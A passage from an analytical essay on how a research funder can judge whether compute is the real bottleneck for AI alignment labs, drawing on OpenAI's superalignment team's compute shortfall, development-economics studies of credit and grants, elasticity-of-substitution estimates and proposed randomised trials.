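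A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, reported the size of the shortfall. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One of the team's researchers said most of that was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

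How far OpenAI fell short depends on how much compute it had promised the team, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever defined this. The promise could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If the team got 1.5% a year, it got 7.5% of the promised amount on the first reading and 30% on the second. On the third reading it was on schedule, although OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year.

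OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but the 1–2% seems to be a share of what the company had while the team existed. If that total had doubled since the promise, 1.5% of it would equal 3% of the original amount, which is still below 5% and far below 20%.

The team's low compute use reflects the priorities of OpenAI's managers more than the needs of the team's researchers. Managers refused the team's requests for compute, and Kahn reports that the shortage stopped it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, though it did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Any GPU-hours given to the team would have been unavailable for the company's other work, which the managers repeatedly put first. An outsider with only the usage logs wouldn't have seen the refused requests, and might have concluded that alignment research didn't need much compute.

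The evidence has limits. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They also disagreed about timing. Five said the trouble grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but another said it had existed from the beginning. A team that doesn't pay for its compute also has reason to ask for more than it needs, so a refused request is weaker evidence of a shortage than a measurement of unmet need would be.

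Even if the team badly needed more compute, it may not have been able to use the full 20%. Farrow and Marantz valued the promise at potentially more than $1 billion. The team had about 25 people by the time OpenAI disbanded it, so $1 billion spread over four years would have given each of them $10 million of compute a year. With that much, the team might soon have run short of people to design and check experiments. Its work could easily have been limited by compute at 1% and by people at 20%, and the logs from 1% can't show where the limit would have changed.

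### Other reasons for low use

A funder should check several explanations for low use, including rationing, before deciding that researchers don't need compute. The table lists signs that might distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | What the records might show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Rationing | Refused requests, and heavy use of whatever the team gets | More compute |
| Too few engineers | Many failed jobs, or assigned chips that do little | An engineer |
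| Slow or full storage | Chips that wait for data | Better storage |
| Poor timing | Months of little use, then a rush | Hours that carry over |
| Access rules | Few eligible applicants, and many enquiries from others | Wider eligibility |
| Little need for compute | Few requests, no refusals and no queue | Something other than compute |

Several of these can occur together, and fixing one may expose another. The lab at the start of this section had slow storage and needed an engineer to fix it. If the lab had then doubled its busy share, it might have finished its experiments early and left some of its award unused. Its allocation utilisation would then have fallen because the lab had become more efficient.

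Timing can make usage figures especially misleading for a small lab. Suppose a lab gets 12,000 GPU-hours for a year, or 1,000 a month, but the researcher who will use them starts in month seven and then uses 1,500 a month. The lab has used nothing by the halfway point and 9,000 hours, or 75%, by the end of the year. It lacked a researcher for the first six months, and at its later rate it could have run out of compute within two more months. A funder who saw only the yearly average might conclude that the lab had a third more compute than it needed.

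A group that never requests compute is the hardest to interpret. Its members might be theorists who are happy with a laptop, or they might have given up on large experiments years ago because they had neither the GPUs nor anyone who could run the experiments. The records look the same in both cases, so a funder would have to ask the group what it would have run with more resources, or lend it some GPUs and an engineer.

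## Testing a stated bottleneck by relieving it

A funder can lend a group some GPUs and an engineer to see whether the group then produces more useful research. Surveys, applications and usage logs don't show this, because a lab can sincerely ask for compute, spend salary money on it and keep every chip busy, yet produce no more useful research than before. To measure the marginal product of compute, a funder has to give some labs more of it than others and compare their output.

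To test whether compute is the bottleneck, a funder has to choose which labs get more of it at random, or find a rule that had nearly the same effect. Otherwise the compute may go to the labs that ask most persuasively, which might have had a good year anyway. Suppose a foundation draws lots among 100 labs and gives 50 of them another 10,000 GPU-hours each, worth $20,000 per lab. A year later, those labs have run an average of 14 experiments and the others 12. If the gap is too large to be luck, $20,000 of compute bought about two experiments, whatever the labs said they needed. The foundation could also spend $20,000 per lab on five researcher-weeks in a different random group, and compare how many more experiments each kind of funding produced.

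### Loans and grants to small firms

Development economists had the same problem with credit. Almost any firm will take a loan at a below-market rate, so high uptake doesn't show that firms are short of credit. In *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?*, Banerjee and Duflo (2014) looked at what firms did with the money. A firm that is short of credit will use a cheap loan to produce more, whereas a firm that can already borrow all it wants at the market rate will use it to replace more expensive loans and will expand only once it has replaced them all.

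The same reasoning applies to free compute. A lab that already buys as much compute as it wants can use every free credit and cut its own cloud spending to match, so the funder has to look at the lab's total compute and output.

Indian banks had to make 40% of their loans to a "priority sector" that included small industrial firms. In January 1998, the government raised the limit on the value of these firms' plant and machinery from 6.5 million to 30 million rupees. Two years later it cut the limit to 10 million. Medium-sized firms therefore gained easier access to credit, and many then lost it, for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects. Banerjee and Duflo collected one bank's records on 249 firms and compared the newly eligible firms with smaller ones that had been eligible throughout.

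Loans to the newly eligible firms grew faster than loans to the smaller firms after 1998 and slower after 2000, and sales and profits followed the same pattern. A 1% increase in bank credit raised sales by about 0.75%. For the average firm, an extra rupee of credit brought in 1.05 rupees of profit before interest, while similar firms paid market rates of 30% to 60%. The firms could have profited from borrowing more even at those rates, so many of them must have been short of credit.

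This conclusion holds only if nothing else affected medium-sized firms differently at the same times. The reversal in 2000 supports that assumption, because another cause would have had to appear and disappear on the same schedule. A simple comparison of loans and profits that ignored the rule changes gave a much lower return. Banerjee and Duflo suggest that the bank was lending more to some of its weakest clients to save them from bankruptcy. Similarly, if a foundation gives extra compute to struggling labs, its best-supplied grantees may look unproductive even though the compute helped them.

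For *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (2008), de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff surveyed 408 very small businesses in Sri Lanka, such as groceries and bicycle repairers, and varied their capital by giving randomly chosen owners grants worth 10,000 or 20,000 rupees (about $100 or $200). Half the grants were cash, and half were equipment or stock the owner chose. The larger grant exceeded the median firm's entire capital, excluding land and buildings.

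Over two years of quarterly surveys, the extra capital earned 4.6% to 5.3% a month, well above market interest rates. The lottery included owners whether or not they would have applied for a loan, so it could reveal a shortage of capital that low uptake of credit would have hidden. When de Mel and colleagues estimated the return by comparing firms without using the lottery, their estimate was less than half as large, probably because owners reported their capital imprecisely.

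Returns varied widely around the average. More able owners and those in households with few wage earners earned more from the money, while firms owned by women had no positive return. Similarly, a foundation could find that compute helps labs on average and still waste it on a kind of lab that doesn't benefit.

The Sri Lankan experiment also compared cash with goods, which is similar to an alignment funder's choice between unrestricted and restricted grants. Cash raised monthly profits by 6.7% of the grant's value and goods by 4.2%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The smaller cash grant even seemed to raise profits by more rupees than the larger one. This analysis used 385 firms and up to nine surveys of each, far more data than an alignment funder is likely to have.

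### Scientists who narrowly won or lost

Research funders seldom award grants by lottery, but they do use cut-off scores. Applicants just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it, so economists can compare the two groups almost as if the funder had chosen between them at random. They call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, applied this method to 13,474 applications to the Research Council of Norway. They estimated that a grant added 5.14 articles in the second to fourth years after the application, a period in which unsuccessful applicants published about nine on average. Their records of which panel judged each application were incomplete, so they inferred the cut-offs from the winners' scores.

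An earlier study of the NIH found that a grant led to only about one extra publication over five years. One likely reason is that American scientists who lose an NIH grant can often find money elsewhere, whereas the Research Council is Norway's main funder in every discipline. Adda and colleagues also describe an emergency programme of grants for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists after the USSR collapsed. The grants more than doubled publications and kept people in science. These results suggest that grants have the largest effect where researchers have few other sources of money, as one would expect if money were a bottleneck for some scientists and not others.

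The gap between winners and losers also becomes harder to interpret over time. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers stopped competing. A difference in their output after ten years would reflect the later grants as well as the first one.

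UK AISI could make a similar comparison between its weakest winners and the best of the 41 finalists it rejected, though each group might have only a dozen projects. Even a clear result would show only that money helps, not whether staff, equipment or time away from teaching was scarce, because winners can spend a grant on any of these.

Funders who think a field is short of ideas sometimes pay researchers to work on a specified topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH calls for such work to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study, and found that it takes a lot. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a "qualitatively small" change in direction would cost four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

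*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists mostly applied to funding calls that resembled their previous work. A scientist in the top percentile for similarity to a call was affected about 100 times as strongly as one at the 80th percentile. More generous calls attracted more applicants, but money mattered much less than similarity. If an alignment funder offers modest grants for a new research agenda and gets no applications, the grants may have been too small to make anyone switch. The lack of applications doesn't show that the agenda is bad or that nobody is capable of pursuing it.

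It is less clear whether paying people to switch is worth it. Myers found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost. In Norway, programmes open to any topic raised publications more than other programmes did. But a Dutch study that Adda and colleagues cite found an effect for thematic calls and none for an open programme.

### How well people and compute replace each other

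Some economists have tried to estimate from company data how useful compute is to AI research. Their central question is how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of it. Whitfill and Wu used a formula in which this depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

research effort = (γ × C^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

C is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as σ approaches zero it approaches the fixed recipe.

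To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research they want to do. In that case,

ln(C ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by doubling compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. If companies instead quadruple compute per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is high because the companies greatly increased compute per employee as chips became cheaper relative to staff. It would make people and compute good substitutes.

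Whitfill and Wu's other model counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. This model gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that a company makes no extra progress if it adds researchers without running more large experiments.

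The two estimates use the same prices and staff numbers, but they conflict because the models treat different things as the input. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the first model is closer to the truth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might learn to do it better.

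The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. With compute prices calculated differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That drop crosses 1, the line between substitutes and complements, although they describe their results as similar across such checks.

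How much this matters to a funder depends on how large a change it wants to make. The table shows how research effort changes if a lab adds researchers but no compute, using the formula with equal weights on people and compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | Twice the researchers | Ten times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | No change | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times the effort | 1.8 times | 2 times |
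| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times | No limit |

If a lab doubles its staff, every elasticity from 0.5 upwards gives a gain of between 33% and 47%. The exact elasticity matters much more if AI systems are about to supply ten or a thousand times as much research labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), at which even unlimited labour would speed up progress only about 30-fold. But a funder of any size would want to rule out an elasticity near zero, which Whitfill and Wu's second model doesn't do.

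*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the output elasticity of compute, which is the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in compute, from company spending. If a company minimises its costs in a competitive market, this elasticity equals the share of its research budget that it spends on compute. Ho and Whitfill guess that the share is about two-thirds. If the share stays constant, ten times the compute would give 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times the research effort.

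That is very close to a guess by a researcher on Google's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, that the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. The stated belief and the spending pattern agree, but neither measures output. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if companies don't choose inputs perfectly, spending shares reflect the companies' beliefs about marginal products. If managers and researchers at AI companies share a mistaken belief about compute, it will affect both the budget and the guess.

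Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 estimates of σ as inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, but recognise that this is expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. A manager who expected no gain from doubling either one alone, but twice the progress from doubling both, would be describing work that needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions. These answers would be more useful than simply naming "compute" or "talent" as the bottleneck, though managers could still get all three wrong.

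Ho and Whitfill also propose giving researchers random compute budgets to see how compute affects the number of innovations they find. They warn that such experiments may not settle whether a method works in the largest models, because few organisations can afford to train one.

### A trial for alignment labs

An alignment funder could run a trial without access to the largest models. Suppose a foundation has applications from 90 labs, all about as good as the weakest it normally funds. It promises each lab a grant worth $100,000 and asks whether the lab would prefer compute, money for hiring or unrestricted cash. A lottery then gives each lab a 50% chance of receiving its choice and a 25% chance of receiving each of the other two.

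A lab benefits most from naming its real first choice, because naming a grant doubles the lab's chance of receiving it. Among labs that made the same request, the foundation assigns grants at random. It can therefore test which grant works best and whether the labs knew this in advance.

| What the foundation finds | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Labs do best with what they asked for | Requests are a good guide to bottlenecks |
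| Compute works best, whatever labs asked for | Compute is scarce, but requests are a poor guide |
| Cash does as well as the requested input | Labs can buy what they need |
| All three grants do about equally well | Labs moved their own money around, or already had a good balance |

To distinguish the two explanations in the last row, the foundation would need each lab's total spending on staff and compute before and after the grant. It could also limit the trial to labs that spend less than $100,000 on each input, so that they can't fully offset a restricted grant. If a fourth group went a year without a grant, the foundation could measure how much any of the grants added.

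Hiring creates two further problems. A lab that takes eight months to find someone will have little to show after a year, while a lab with cloud credits can start immediately. The new recruit may also come from another lab in the trial. Suppose a researcher leaves a lab that got compute, where they added five experiments a year, for a lab that got hiring money, where they add six. The move shifts the comparison by 11 experiments a year in favor of hiring, although the field gains only one.

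The biggest difficulty is the number of labs. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

labs per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)².

Suppose output varies between labs with a standard deviation of 60% of the average, and one kind of grant raises output by 20% more than another. The standard deviation is then 3 times the difference, so the foundation would need 16 × 3², or 144, labs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Three groups would require 432 labs and $43 million. Coefficient Giving could afford this, but a field of perhaps 1,400 people doesn't have 432 labs.

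With 30 labs in each group, the foundation could reliably detect only a difference of about 44% or more. It would need roughly four times as many labs to find out whether labs that asked for compute benefit more from it than other labs do, even if that difference were as large as the one between grants.

Measuring each lab's output before the grants would help somewhat, because the foundation could then subtract the part of its later output that was predictable. For compute, the foundation could also give the same lab extra GPU-hours in randomly chosen quarters and compare them with the other quarters, much as METR compared developers with themselves. But a lab that knows the schedule might save its large experiments for the quarters with extra compute, which would make the compute look more useful than it is. The design doesn't suit hiring, since few good researchers would accept a job that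 starts and stops at random.

The foundation must also decide what counts as output. If it counts experiments, compute has an obvious advantage. Counting papers favors topics that are quick to write up, and citations take years to accumulate. The effects of Norway's grants took two to four years to show up in Adda and colleagues' measure. Publications are also probably more disputed as a sign of progress in alignment than in medicine or physics.

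Reviewers could rate each lab's work without knowing which grant it received, but reviewers who disagree about which alignment research is useful would give different ratings. The foundation could appoint two panels with opposing views and fix the scoring rules before the draw. The result would be fairly convincing if both panels preferred the same grant. If they preferred different grants, the answer would depend on which panel's idea of progress the foundation accepts.

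The bottleneck may have changed by the time the ratings arrive. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on their own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% in August. They also cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had.

Even a sound trial's result could quickly become outdated. The lab with 24 researcher-weeks and 20,000 GPU-hours is short of people, so a trial there would find that extra compute adds nothing. If AI agents then halve the researcher time per experiment, the lab will have enough people for 24 experiments but enough compute for only 20, and extra compute would let it run more.

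Paying for those agents also uses up the compute grant, so the foundation should ask labs to record spending on agents and experiments separately. It could also run short trials, for example by giving teams random monthly budgets for each. The trials would measure only what teams can do in a month, but the foundation could repeat them as the tools improve.

### Combining weak signals

A foundation that has to decide before it can run a trial can still combine the evidence it has. *Bayes' rule* says how much each signal should change its mind:

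new odds = old odds × (share of constrained researchers who show the signal ÷ share of unconstrained researchers who show it).

Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3) that compute limits a particular researcher's work. It also thinks that 80% of researchers limited by compute would name it in a survey, and so would 50% of other researchers. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for alignment researchers. If the researcher names compute, the odds become (2 ÷ 3) × (80 ÷ 50), or about 1.07 to 1, and the probability rises to about 52%.

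The foundation then learns that the researcher uses nearly all of her allocated compute. Suppose 90% of constrained researchers do this, but so do 40% of unconstrained researchers, some of whom only want to avoid losing unused hours. The odds that she is constrained rise to 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 71%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 imaginary researchers and adds a row for signals that share a cause.

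| What the foundation knows | Compute binds | Compute doesn't bind | Probability that it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Researcher names compute | 320 | 300 | 52% |
| Also uses it heavily, independent signals | 288 | 120 | 71% |
| Also uses it heavily, signals with a shared cause | 288 | 210 | 58% |

The 71% is right only if, among unconstrained researchers, those who name compute as their bottleneck are no more likely than the others to use it heavily. That seems doubtful, because someone who likes large experiments will probably name compute and use every chip she can get, even if a better idea or a good engineer would help her more.

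Suppose that, because of such tastes, 70% of the unconstrained researchers who name compute also use it heavily, compared with 10% of those who don't name it. The overall share of heavy users among unconstrained researchers is still 40%, so the foundation's separate figures for each signal wouldn't reveal the link. But 210 unconstrained researchers now show both signals instead of 120, and the probability is only 58%. If every unconstrained heavy user named compute, the probability would be 55%, barely higher than with the survey answer alone.

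The foundation could learn more from a small randomised test that lends these researchers extra compute in randomly chosen months. A researcher passes if blind reviewers see better work in those months. Suppose 80% of constrained researchers pass, and 20% of unconstrained ones pass by luck. Then about 230 of the 288 constrained researchers in the last row would pass, along with 42 of the 210 unconstrained ones. The probability that a researcher is constrained would rise from 58% to 85% for those who passed. A taste for large experiments could still distort this result if the reviewers shared it.
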